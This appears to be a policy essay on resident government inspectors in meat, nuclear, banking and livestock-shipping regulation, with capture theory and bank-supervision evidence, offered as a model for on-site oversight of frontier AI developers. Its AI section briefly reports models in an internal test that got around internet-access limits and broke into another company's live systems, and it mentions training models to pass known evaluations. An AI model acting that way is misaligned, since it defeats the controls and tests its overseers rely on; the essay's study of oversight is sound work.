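# Resident inspectors inside regulated firms as a model for on-site oversight of AI developers

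## What resident inspectors do in four industries

A resident inspector is a government official whose regular workplace is the regulated firm's site. The United States stations such officials in slaughterhouses, nuclear power stations and its largest banks. Australia puts them aboard ships exporting live sheep and cattle. The arrangement has drawn new interest because some people who study artificial intelligence want outsiders to work inside the companies that build the most capable AI systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites the American nuclear, banking and meat laws as precedents.

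An official who spends every day at one firm can learn things that a visitor would miss. The same closeness carries a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. Capture can happen without a bribe or a job offer. In cultural capture, inspectors absorb the outlook of the people they work beside. Job offers matter too, and the movement of staff between regulator and industry is called the revolving door. The two standard remedies are rotation, which moves inspectors to another site after a fixed number of years, and a cooling-off period, during which a former inspector may not work for a firm they inspected. Fee funding is another concern, since many regulators depend on charges to the firms they regulate. Inspectors may also face retaliation for unwelcome findings, and foreign buyers may press a government to inspect more strictly or more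 cheaply.

### Residents, visitors and auditors

Periodic inspectors visit a site to examine a chosen subject, then leave. Three specialists from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American reactor regulator, made such a visit to the Palisades plant in Michigan between 23 February and 20 March 2026. Ziolkowski's report to the operator, *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), is dated 31 August and lists two findings of very low safety significance. A resident inspector would have been at the plant before the visit and during the five months between the visit and the report.

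An internal auditor may know the firm as well as a resident inspector does, but works for the firm, which decides what happens to the findings. A third-party auditor comes from outside, but the firm usually chooses and pays the auditor and negotiates what the auditor may see. A resident inspector's authority comes from law, so the firm cannot end the inspection or narrow its scope.

The definition fits some of the four jobs better than others. A bank examiner may have a desk at the bank even though no statute requires it, and a ship observer is on site only for the length of a voyage.

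### Meat plants

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, published in early 1906, described the filth in Chicago's packing houses. President Theodore Roosevelt sent two investigators, who confirmed much of his account, and Congress passed the Federal Meat Inspection Act that June. Congress had already ordered inspection of some export meat in 1890 and 1891 to satisfy European buyers.

Section 603 of title 21 of the US Code requires government inspectors to examine animals before slaughter, and section 604 requires them to examine the carcasses afterwards. The inspectors work for the Food Safety and Inspection Service, part of the Department of Agriculture. Their day starts in the pens, where they watch the animals at rest and in motion for signs of disease. On the slaughter line, inspectors at fixed stations check heads, organs and carcasses and pull aside anything suspect, and a government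 veterinarian decides the doubtful cases. Other inspectors check the plant's cleanliness before work begins and review its food-safety records. The word "resident" fits slaughterhouse inspectors best, because an inspector of plants that only process meat may visit several sites a day.

The law gives inspectors access to every part of the plant by day or night, whether or not it is running. The Treasury pays for ordinary shifts, and the plant pays for overtime and holidays.

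### Nuclear power stations

In the mid-1970s, reactor inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission travelled to plants from five regional offices. Ernst Volgenau, who ran the agency's inspection office, estimated in *NRC Inspection Alternatives* (1977) that they spent about 25% of their time inspecting on site. He complained that visiting inspectors had to place a great deal of trust in the operator's own records. A trial that began in 1974 had stationed two inspectors near the plants, covering four sites between them, and he thought it had gone well enough to extend.

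Volgenau's paper compared five arrangements. Keeping the regional system would give 175,000 hours on site in fiscal 1981. Full-time inspectors at every site would raise that to 375,000 and multiply direct observation and measurement by eight, for about 30% more money. Continuous presence at operating reactors would give 825,000 hours. Adding a permanent inspector in the control room would raise that to 1.32 million, at nearly twice the cost of the existing programme. Volgenau chose the full-time inspectors. He reasoned that too little of importance happened at night to justify the extra staff or to make a worthwhile job for a good inspector. He also listed the drawback of his choice, a high risk that inspectors would lose their objectivity.

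Twenty inspectors took up posts in 1978, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 sped up an expansion already under way, and by 1981 every operating plant had a resident inspector. Recruitment lagged at first, and the NRC had 40 of the 49 inspectors it wanted at resident sites in fiscal 1979.

According to the NRC, residents' daily work includes visiting the control room, reading the operators' log, observing tests and repairs, and checking whether the plant has fixed the faults it has recorded. They also hear safety complaints from plant workers and make the first assessment when something goes wrong. The NRC had about 150 residents in 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

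A federal regulation, 10 C.F.R. 50.70, sets out what the plant owes them. In FindLaw's text of the rule, the operator must supply a rent-free office with visual and acoustic privacy, and the suggested size for a site with one reactor is 250 square feet. Residents get immediate access equal to that of regular employees, once they have met the security and radiation rules. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. (That last rule matters more than the floor space, since an inspector whom everybody expects sees a tidier plant.)

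Resident inspectors watch a plant only part of the time. NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) assigns two residents to sites with one or two reactors and three to sites with three. At least one resident, or a qualified substitute, should be on site each working day, and a gap should not exceed three consecutive working days. Each site must also get at least 50 hours of inspection a year on nights, weekends and holidays, at times the plant cannot predict. Nights and weekends alone total roughly 5,600 hours a year, so this minimum covers less than 1% of that time.

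The operator pays for most of this, but the residents remain NRC employees. The NRC recovers costs through hourly service fees and annual charges, although the law excludes some costs from recovery (letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

The assessments of the NRC's resident inspectors go into public quarterly reports, according to NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*. The reports normally omit findings that the agency classes as minor, which inspectors give to the plant to correct. NRC managers must also ensure that inspectors do not track trends in minor issues. The published record will probably shrink further. In March 2026 the commission voted for changes that, combined with others, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, and NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* predicts fewer documented findings of very low significance. Each plant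 will keep its two resident inspectors, who will take over some of the work of visiting teams.

The rotation limit for resident inspectors has doubled in under thirty years. In 1997 residents had to move after five years, and the NRC (1997) judged that this seemed to have helped keep them objective, even as it planned a trial of a seven-year limit. In September 2025 the commission raised the limit to ten years. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) attributes the change to continuing difficulty in filling the posts, and the NRC reports that seven resident offices fell below 90% staffing that year. The decision includes no finding that long postings had proved harmless. Residents should not normally return to a former site, though a regional head can allow it after four years elsewhere.

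Under its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, the NRC also has residents spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. A manager watches each inspector at work and records a judgement of their objectivity, which the chapter defines as freedom from both antagonism and partiality. The chapter also directs senior managers to ask the plants for feedback. The agency discourages residents from joining social activities that involve plant employees, which is awkward in a small town where the plant may be the main employer. The early programme called the presence of another inspector the best protection against losing objectivity.

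These manuals contain no cooling-off period specific to residents. The general federal law on former officials, 18 U.S.C. 207, limits how they may represent a new employer before the government but does not stop them from taking the job.

### Banks

In bank supervision, inspectors are called examiners. Supervision here means oversight by officials who may demand almost any information from a firm and have discretion in how they act on it. The job of examiner dates to the National Bank Acts of 1863 and 1864, which created federally chartered banks. Under 12 U.S.C. 481, the Comptroller of the Currency appoints examiners, who may investigate all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath.

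The Comptroller's office chose to keep resident teams at the largest banks, which the statute does not require, because these banks' business had become too big and too changeable for an annual visit. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, which oversees the parent companies, had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight most important ones. British regulators, who oversee similar banks, mostly work from their own offices.

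Bank examiners spend their days reading risk reports, loan files and committee papers, and meeting the managers who made the decisions. Much of the skill lies in asking for documents that nobody offered. When examiners find a weakness, they write to the bank's management or board and set a deadline for fixing it.

Banks pay for the Comptroller's office through assessments, and the Federal Reserve charges the large companies it supervises. Examination reports are confidential, and a bank may not publish its own. The public normally sees only the formal orders issued after persuasion fails. Examiners at large banks have usually rotated after about five years. Banking also has the firmest cooling-off rule of the four industries. A senior examiner may not take a job with the bank they oversaw for one year after leaving the agency. Congress passed that rule in 2004, after the Comptroller's lead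 examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington went to work for the bank.

### Livestock ships

In August 2017 about 2,400 sheep died, mostly of heat, on the *Awassi Express* during a voyage to the Gulf. Australian television broadcast footage from the ship in April 2018, and the government began placing independent observers on livestock ships that month. The observers work for the federal agriculture department, which can require a ship to carry one as a condition of the export.

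The exporter supplies stock handlers to look after the animals and, on some voyages, a government-accredited veterinarian, whom it hires and pays. The observer was added so that someone aboard would have no stake in the shipment. An observer walks the decks each day and checks ventilation, water, feed, crowding and signs of heat stress, takes photographs, counts the dead and reports to the department. The observer also eats with the crew and sleeps a few decks from the animals for two or three weeks, which is both the closest and the shortest residence of the four.

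Exporters pay much of the cost through the department's charges. The department publishes a summary of each observed voyage instead of the observer's full notes.

### The four regimes compared

| | US meat plants | US nuclear plants | Largest US banks | Australian livestock ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 1906 Act, after *The Jungle* | 1974 trial; programme from 1978; faster growth after Three Mile Island | National Bank Acts of 1863–64; resident teams came later | *Awassi Express* footage, 2018 |
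| Employer | Food Safety and Inspection Service | NRC | Comptroller's office or a Federal Reserve Bank | Federal agriculture department |
| Who pays | Taxpayers; plants pay for overtime | Mostly plant operators, through fees | Banks, through assessments | Largely exporters, through charges |
| Access | Every part of the plant, at any hour | Same as regular employees, without warning | All the bank's affairs; officers under oath | Animals, decks and voyage records |
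| Power to stop work | Inspector can stop a line; agency can withdraw inspection | Agency, by order | Agency, by order or closure | Observer reports; department controls export approvals |
| Published | Enforcement letters and inspection data | Quarterly reports, normally without minor findings | Formal orders; examination reports stay secret | Voyage summaries |
| Rotation | No single fixed term comparable to the NRC's | Ten years at a site | Usually about five years | New posting each voyage |
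| Cooling-off | General federal limits on former officials | General federal limits on former officials | One year for senior examiners | No bar specific to observers |

### Why the power to stop work differs

Meat from a slaughterhouse cannot enter interstate commerce without the government's mark, and an inspector must examine it before it gets the mark. If the inspectors leave, the plant has to stop. Federal rules define a suspension as an interruption in the assignment of inspectors, so the government shuts a slaughterhouse by withdrawing them. An inspector on the floor can also hold back a carcass, reject a piece of equipment or halt the line without asking headquarters. Such a stop can be as short as ten minutes, which costs the company money but does not endanger anybody.

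The NRC's three-day rule allows a reactor to run for days without its resident inspector. The inspector checks a sample of the operator's work, and the operator remains responsible for safety. Volgenau gave a philosophical reason for this, that inspection cannot put safety into a plant. There is also a practical reason, since shutting down a reactor is a technical operation with its own risks. Residents report serious problems to the operators and to their own managers, and the NRC can then modify, suspend or revoke the licence by order, under the procedures in its enforcement manual.

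It is harder to stop only part of a bank's business. If an examiner could suspend payments, depositors would hear of it and rush to withdraw their money, and the bank would fail from a problem it might have survived. Examiners therefore press banks in private, and officials well above them decide whether to issue an order or close the bank. On a ship, the master is in command, and by the time sheep begin to die of heat, the nearest suitable port may be days away. The department has the most power before loading, when it can refuse the export or attach conditions to it.

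Three of the four resident inspectors therefore depend on someone else to act on what they report. The meat inspector depends on this much less, which makes meat inspection an unusual precedent for AI development, where people have not yet agreed on what would count as passing an inspection.

### Frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Third-party evaluators, organisations outside both the companies and the government, already test many of these models. They have mostly worked off-site, sending a model questions and tasks shortly before its release.

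Charnock and colleagues argue that testing only the finished product misses risks that arise inside the company, where developers use their newest models for research and give them access to internal systems. Their main example is an internal test at OpenAI in which models got around limits on internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An evaluator who sees only the finished product cannot tell whether the company's monitoring would catch such behaviour. They propose embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access to its systems, staff and documents.

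This arrangement still falls short of resident inspection. Charnock and colleagues describe independent experts who work under terms agreed with the company, which could still refuse a request if it gave specific reasons. Government is involved mainly when a finding is escalated to someone with the power to act on it. One argument for using government officials instead is that a statute could give them a right of entry that does not depend on the company's goodwill. Full-time teams would also be affordable because there are few frontier developers.

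It is less clear whether those officials would need desks in the building. Most of the evidence at an AI company is on computers, as it is at a bank, and British regulators supervise banks mostly without stationing staff there. Charnock and colleagues favour working on site partly for security, because evaluators can then examine sensitive systems without the company sending copies outside.

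## Theory: why an inspector on site learns more and may report less

A firm that knows when an inspection will happen and what it will cover can prepare for it. Managers can clear overdue paperwork and decide who will answer questions. A resident inspector is also there on days nobody prepared for, and hears things that people say in corridors but never write down. An inspector who has walked past the same pump for two years knows what it normally sounds like, which a visitor would not. Firms also learn to pass fixed tests. An AI company that knows roughly which questions an evaluator will put to its model can train the model to do well on them, but it is harder to prepare for an inspector who may ask about anything.

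Residents still depend on the firm for much of what they learn. Twenty examiners cannot read everything that a large bank's staff write, so they mostly read what managers have already sorted and summarised. Traders who want to keep a secret can also still talk in private.

The inspector nevertheless learns things the government does not know, and has some freedom to decide what to do about them. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (Wills, 2025) favours supervision of AI companies but would allow it only where no other form of regulation can do the job, partly because giving officials so much discretion is risky. A firm may want to buy the silence of an inspector with private knowledge.

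### A government, an inspector and a firm

The economist Jean Tirole modeled this problem with three parties: a principal who wants a job done well but cannot watch it, an agent who does the job, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. His examples in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) include a manager, a foreman and a worker, and the economics profession, a doctoral adviser and a student. In resident inspection, the government is the principal, the inspector is the supervisor and the firm is the agent.

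If the supervisor and the agent cannot make private deals, the principal can pay the supervisor a flat wage. The supervisor then gains nothing by lying and may as well tell the truth. This stops working once the agent can do the supervisor favours that the principal cannot see, because a flat wage gives the supervisor no reason to refuse them. In Tirole's extreme case, the supervisor can always understate the faults in a worker's output, and the principal sees only that the goods arrived. The supervisor is then useless, and the principal does better not to hire one.

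*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) applied the idea to a regulated monopoly. Congress is the principal and a regulatory agency is the supervisor. The firm knows its costs but Congress does not, so Congress has to pay enough to keep a high-cost firm running, and a low-cost firm can pocket the difference. The agency sometimes discovers the firm's costs. It cannot forge evidence, but it can claim to have found nothing. Only a low-cost firm has a reason to buy that silence, since a high-cost firm earns no excess profit either way.

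Let Φ be what the firm gains if the agency stays silent. A favour worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $(1 + λ), because a dinner or a job offer is usually worth less to the official than it costs the firm, and may also bring legal trouble. The most the firm can offer is therefore worth Φ/(1 + λ) to the agency. Suppose Congress pays the agency a bonus of *s* for producing evidence. Silence pays when

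Φ/(1 + λ) > *s*.

Congress can respond by raising the bonus, passing ethics laws that make favours costlier, or reducing Φ so that the firm has less to gain from hiding the truth. Laffont and Tirole emphasise the last response. Its drawback is that, in their model, Congress reduces Φ by weakening the firm's incentive to cut its costs.

Congress sets these terms so that no bribes are paid, but the public bears the burden of the precautions. The risk of collusion may therefore lead to blunter rules and less efficient firms even when the regulator has a clean record.

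An inspector can also agree with the firm not to look in the first place. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this kind of bargain to Tirole's model and found that the principal can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information with little effort. That condition fits an inspector beside a slaughter line better than one who has to search a bank's loan files.

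### Favours and long acquaintance

The favours in these models are mostly non-monetary, because money leaves evidence. According to Laffont and Tirole, a firm can offer the prospect of a job or, if the agency wants to avoid controversy, refrain from criticising it in public. Tirole describes foremen who cover for their workers and get a calmer workshop in return. Even a favour that the principal can see may not prove collusion, because a contractor that hires a former official can always say it wanted the official's talent.

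The hope of a job can also influence an inspector without anyone proposing a deal, so there may be no corrupt agreement for an investigator to find. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) note that economists often treat jobs and bribes as substitutes, and they build a model to examine how the two differ.

No court will enforce a tacit bargain, so the two sides need another reason to keep it. Tirole's explanation is that people who expect to deal with each other for years can return favours and punish betrayals, which becomes easier the longer the relationship lasts. The firm, unlike the government, also knows roughly what the inspector saw, so it can better check whether the inspector has been loyal. Tirole thought this helped to explain why large organisations move their managers around, and why they pay for outside consultants who know less about the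 business.

The longer an inspector stays at one site, the better they know its equipment, down to how a pump normally sounds. But a long stay also makes it easier for the inspector and the firm to keep a tacit bargain in which the inspector reports less. Any limit on the length of postings that is meant to prevent such bargains therefore loses some of the inspector's knowledge of the site.

### A worked example

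Some invented figures illustrate the condition. An inspector discovers a violation that is worth $10m to the firm if it goes unreported. Each dollar the firm spends on favours is worth 30 cents to the inspector, which makes 1 + λ about 3.3. The inspector loses $2m in pay, pension and reputation if found to have stayed silent, and gets no bonus for reporting.

The firm would spend up to $10m, so it can offer favours worth $3m. With a 10% chance of exposure, the inspector's expected loss is only $0.2m. The government might try to make exposure more likely, perhaps by auditing the inspector's work, or it might post a second inspector to the site.

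| Inspectors | Chance of exposure | Most the firm can offer each | Expected loss for each | Does silence pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | $3m | $0.2m | Yes |
| One | 80% | $3m | $1.6m | Yes |
| Two | 10% | $1.5m | $0.2m | Yes |
| Two | 80% | $1.5m | $1.6m | No |

Neither change is enough alone, but together they are just enough. More generally, an inspector gains by staying silent when *kG/n* > *qL*. Here *G* is the firm's gain, *k* is the value to an inspector of a dollar's worth of favours, *n* is the number of inspectors, *q* is the chance of exposure and *L* is the loss from exposure. With one inspector, even certain exposure wouldn't deter silence, because it costs $2m and the favours are worth $3m. At a 10% chance of exposure, deterring silence would take sixteen inspectors. The government could instead reduce the firm's gain, but with one inspector and a 10% chance of exposure,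 it would have to bring that gain below about $670,000.

A small change in the numbers would reverse the result for two inspectors. If a dollar of favours were worth 33 cents instead of 30, both would stay silent. The example also assumes that the firm has to silence both inspectors, which is true only if each has seen the violation and can report it without the other's help. Two inspectors who divide a site between them, or who both report through the same manager, may give little more protection than one.

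The example assumes that inspectors have no conscience and value a gamble at its average outcome. It also assumes that the firm keeps its $10m even if the silence is exposed. If exposure wiped out that gain, an 80% chance of it would leave the firm expecting only $2m. That would buy favours worth $0.6m, less than the inspector's expected loss of $1.6m, so a single inspector would report. Taking back a firm's profits from a concealed violation could therefore be as effective as adding a second inspector.

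### Capture without a bargain

The inspector in the example recognises the violation, but real regulators who go easy on a firm often seem to believe that they are doing the right thing. To explain this, Kwak (2014) argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that regulators trust people they see as part of their own group, defer to people of higher status and pick up the views of people they know socially. These tendencies are likely to favour a bank over its customers, because the examiner meets bankers every day.

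Kwak's most telling example comes from 2010, when staff setting up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," and then named the bank regulator they worked for. Kwak connects the remark to the practice of stationing examiners at large banks. It is only one anecdote, though, and the examiner may have meant little more than that they worked in the same building.

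He also draws on experiments. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, even though platoon assignment was random. In another experiment, researchers gave some players "star" status after a trivia quiz, in effect at random, and other players then offered the stars more money. These results make cultural capture plausible, but they don't come close to showing that it determines what an examiner writes in a report.

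Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that nobody has found a good way to isolate the effect of cultural capture, since any regulatory decision has several possible causes. In his main case, the loosening of bank rules before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators could give respectable reasons for their decisions, and some would probably have made the same ones without ever meeting a banker. But he thinks it would be a mistake to guard only against bribery just because it is easier to prove.

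If Kwak is right, the remedies in the worked example would be much less effective. A penalty for hiding violations does not deter an inspector who sees no violation, and a second inspector from the same office may well agree with the first. An inspector from another agency might be more useful, since the examiner in Kwak's story clearly regarded the visitors from the new bureau as outsiders.

### How attitudes and enforcement came apart

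Both theories suggest that one could spot a captured inspector by their career or opinions. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, tested this on Australian nursing home inspectors and found three separate things that people call capture. Some inspectors identified with the industry, some sympathised with the problems that homes faced in meeting the standards, and some were not tough. Former senior managers from the industry tended to have less tough attitudes, while inspectors who wanted a job in the industry later tended to show identification and sympathy instead.

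None of this did much to explain how toughly the inspectors enforced the rules. An inspector could sympathise with a home's managers and still write up its failings. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends on the situation more than on the person, and they called restrictions on the revolving door a flawed policy. Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes research that gives this some support, which found that regulators' favouritism towards a former employer faded over time.

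The finding does not apply directly to resident inspectors. Nursing home inspectors visited homes and left, so the study could not show how years at one site would affect them. It also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. This should worry any inspectorate, because an agency that keeps losing its toughest inspectors will become more lenient even if nobody in it takes a favour or changes their mind.

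### Cooperation and outsiders

Firms may also tell a friendly inspector more. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, argues that firms hold information nobody else has and are more willing to share it with a regulator they trust. Her main example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which since 1975 has waived penalties for airlines and their staff when they report safety problems. One scholar put the number of reports at about 900,000. Fatal accidents have become much rarer since the 1960s, although Reiss acknowledges that she cannot attribute this to the reporting scheme.

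She also describes a case in which closeness weakened oversight. In 2007 many Southwest Airlines planes turned out to be breaching a federal safety directive, and some had fatigue cracks. An FAA inspector had apparently raised the problem as early as 2003, but the FAA's principal maintenance inspector was close to Southwest's senior managers and nothing happened. FAA staff let the airline keep flying the planes and warned it of upcoming inspections.

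Reiss's two airline cases suggest a clearer difference between collaboration and capture than she describes. She thinks they differ only by degree, or in hindsight. The waiver was an official policy that generally excluded crimes, as well as problems an airline disclosed because an inspection was coming. It reduced what an airline could gain by hiding a fault, which is the kind of remedy Laffont and Tirole recommend. Southwest, by contrast, got its leniency privately, from officials who hid the problem from the people they worked for.

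In *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) argued that the same conditions encourage both cooperation and corruption, so rotating the regulator's staff and limiting their discretion would reduce both. They proposed including public interest groups in the dealings between regulator and firm, and giving them some power of their own. A consumer group would work rather like the second inspector in the example, since the firm would have to silence the group too, and the group would not share an employer with the first inspector.

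This assumes that the group wants the facts to come out. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the proposal, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take the influence of interest groups seriously enough. In one example from Laffont and Tirole's model, an environmental group wants a polluting monopoly to produce less. Congress sets output lower when it is poorly informed, so the group gains when the agency hides evidence that the firm's costs are high. The low-cost firm's profit is larger when the group is stronger. The result depends on the firm being too important to shut down, and Laffont and Tirole accept that groups that bring in their own information may do good.

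Secrecy is a more practical obstacle, because bank managers who speak frankly to an examiner in confidence might say much less with a campaign group present.

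## Bank studies of what happens when examiners move closer or away

Examiners spend more time at banks in trouble, so a simple comparison can make supervision look harmful. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used the Federal Reserve's records of how its supervisors spend their time. They found that banks the Fed had rated as risky got two to three times as many hours as highly rated banks of similar size, and that banks that got more hours also had more bad loans. The bias can also run the other way. Manela (2018), discussing *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, pointed out that a bad economy could make banks riskier and reduce supervision at the same time, which would make a lack of supervision look worse than it is.

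Natural experiments avoid this problem. An outside event changes supervision at one group of banks but not at a similar group, and researchers compare the two. If the share of risky loans rises by six percentage points in the first group and two in the second, they attribute the four-point difference to the event. This works only if the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the event.

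Some of the events in these studies changed how much time supervisors gave a bank, and others changed the distance between the bank and the examiner's office. Neither change is the same as giving examiners a permanent desk in the bank's building, although a resident team also gives the bank a lot of time and works at no distance from it.

### An office that lost its supervisors

Until September 1983, an office in Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised the savings and loan associations in five states. These associations, also called thrifts, took deposits and lent mostly to home buyers. The office then moved to Dallas at a few months' notice, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division quit. Most of those who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. Only two field supervisors remained to oversee almost 500 thrifts, whereas the normal load was later three per supervisor.

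In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), Kandrac and Schlusche used the move as a natural experiment. The office moved for political reasons, as Texas had wanted it since the 1950s and Arkansas had lost the influence in Congress to keep it. In a 2018 draft, they compared federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere between the end of 1981 and mid-1985. As a share of assets, risky property loans and investments rose about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the district than outside it, and the gap passed 7 points by the end of 1985. The district's thrifts also grew 15% to 21% faster. They reported slightly more capital than other thrifts, but only by using accounting devices. Without these, their capital fell by about 1% of assets relative to the others. Thrifts' net worth averaged only about 3.5% of assets by then, so modest losses on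 the extra loans could make many of them insolvent.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimated that the loss of supervisors caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurer $5.4 billion. To estimate the number of failures, they calculated how much risky loans raised the odds of failure in other districts and applied the result to this one, a method they describe as naive.

Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took on more risk than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri. This suggests that the price of oil, on which much of the district depended, is not the whole explanation. Commercial banks in the district, which had other supervisors, showed no comparable change. The study's main weakness is that it covers one event, in which supervision almost disappeared soon after Congress had allowed thrifts to make riskier loans. It shows that two supervisors are too few for 500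 thrifts, but gives little idea of how many would be enough.

The move also helps to separate the effect of attention from that of distance. It brought the office closer to most Texas thrifts, yet they increased their risk about as much as thrifts in the rest of the district. In early 1986, some 250 supervisors and examiners arrived from other districts for six weeks. They knew the local thrifts only on paper, but the extra risk-taking still stopped growing. This counts against the argument that an inspector needs years at a site, although the problems may have been easy to spot after two years without supervision. The visitors' findings contributed to more than 500 criminal referrals.

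### Banks that rank high in their district

Hirtle and colleagues used the Federal Reserve's division of the country into twelve districts, whose borders date from 1913. A bank with $20 billion in assets would be large in the St. Louis district, where the largest bank had $26 billion in 2014, but small in the New York district, where the largest had $2.6 trillion. Each district's managers watch its largest banks most closely. The five largest banks in each district, along with any others close in size to the fifth, got more than twice the hours of supervision expected from their size, complexity and condition.

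Hirtle and colleagues used data from 1991 to 2014 to match each of these top-ranked banks with two similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. The share of bad loans was about a quarter lower at the top-ranked banks, and their earnings were 40% less volatile. They were no less profitable and did not grow noticeably more slowly. The gap in bad loans widened in downturns, when a bank failure does the most damage. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20% more supervisory hours reduced the volatility of earnings by 9% to 10%.

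Rank is not random, however, because the leading bank in a region may have better managers or more loyal customers, and matching can only partly allow for that. When Hirtle and colleagues controlled for conditions in each district, the difference in the average level of bad loans was no longer statistically significant, though the differences in volatility remained significant. The data also show how many hours supervisors spent on a bank, but not whether they spent them on site. The matched sample excludes the very largest banks, which are the ones with resident teams, because no bank of similar size ranks low in another district. The largest top-ranked bank with a match had just under $100 billion in assets.

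### Closed field offices

Most national banks are too small for a resident team, so examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) travel to them from field offices. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) examines what happened when field offices closed. After a closure, the affected banks paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks at the same time and place.

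Slides from 2017 by Gopalan and colleagues cover offices that opened or closed between 1985 and 2015. The OCC tended to close a small office when a larger one nearby was losing business, so most closures were not caused by the small office's own banks. After a closure, capital ratios at those banks fell by about 2% relative to similar banks, which would take a bank with capital of 8% of assets to about 7.8%. Dividends rose by 10% more than elsewhere. The fall in capital began about a year after the closure and lasted more than four years. The chance of failure rose by about 0.05 percentage points a quarter, or 0.03 in a stricter comparison where the evidence was weaker. Nearby state-chartered banks, which the OCC does not supervise, showed no change. When an office opened, capital rose.

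The fall in capital is surprising, because OCC headquarters could see every bank's capital in its quarterly reports. Gopalan and colleagues argue that reported figures do not fully capture risk, and that local supervisors often make a bank hold more capital than the legal minimum. Their summary for general readers, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017), attributes the effect to information that is hard to collect from far away, and concludes that the benefits of local supervision outweigh any conflicts of interest.

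The evidence that distance itself causes the changes is weaker than the evidence that closures matter. If distance were the cause, the banks whose examiners' driving time increased most should have changed most. In the 2017 slides, that pattern is not statistically significant across all banks, and in the strictest comparison it appears in only one of two size groups. A closure also gives a bank a new team of examiners, who may have less time for it.

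The slides also report a minor result, that banks that had dealt with the closed office for longer reacted less to its closure. Gopalan and colleagues use this to argue that lost relationships do not explain their findings. But capture could also explain the result, because if examiners had already been going easy on banks they had known for a long time, those banks would have had less supervision to lose.

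*The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior* (Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, 2024) reports similar effects from eleven office closures by three federal regulators between 2002 and 2013. Affected banks increased their lending by 6% to 10%, and a standard measure of their distance from insolvency worsened by 19% to 32% of its average. Banks affected before the 2008 crisis were more likely to fail during it. The effects were larger where the new office was farther away, which is better evidence that distance matters than the OCC slides provide. However, Lim and colleagues could not observe which office supervised each bank, so they assumed it was the nearest one.

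Lim and colleagues also describe European research with contrary findings. In late 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of 130 of the most significant banks from national authorities, and those banks reduced their lending and leverage. Lim and colleagues suggest that local knowledge matters less for large international banks. Frontier AI developers are more like those banks than like a small-town lender, so evidence from the American office closures may overstate how much an inspector's distance would affect developers.

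### Inspections that end

European researchers have studied inspectors who visit a bank, review its loans and leave. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, 2023) examines surprise inspections of Portuguese banks in 2012 and 2013. A zombie firm cannot pay its debts but survives because its bank keeps lending to it, which lets the bank avoid admitting a loss. The paper compares lending to zombies and to healthier firms, at inspected and uninspected banks, before and after the inspections. Inspected banks became 20% less likely to refinance a zombie, and many of these firms promptly defaulted. In an earlier version of the paper, the estimated reduction was up to 9 percentage points.

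In another early version, by Degryse, Bonfim and colleagues, the Portuguese banks changed their lending only in the sectors that the inspectors had examined. A resident team that can look at anything might have a wider effect, but the study cannot show this.

Italy offers a cleaner comparison because the choice of banks to inspect was close to random. Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2021), in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, found that inspected banks were more likely to reclassify loans as non-performing. The inspections were unexpected, and Passalacqua and colleagues infer that banks tend to misreport their losses unless someone audits them. Lending fell for a while after the inspections. But the study compares an inspection with no inspection, so it does not show how much inspectors would have found from their own offices.

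*Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks' commercial real estate risk* (Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. In 2021 and 2022, the ECB inspected the commercial property loans of 22 large banks on site, for up to three months each, and carried out desk-based reviews of 15 others. Both groups then set aside more money against bad property loans. The effect of the desk reviews faded after two quarters, while the effect of the inspections was larger and lasted at least eight. But inspections usually ended in binding orders, while the desk reviews were mainly meant to compare banks' practices, so the orders could explain the difference without any effect from the inspectors' presence. Jo and colleagues treat the results as associations because the ECB deliberately chose riskier banks.

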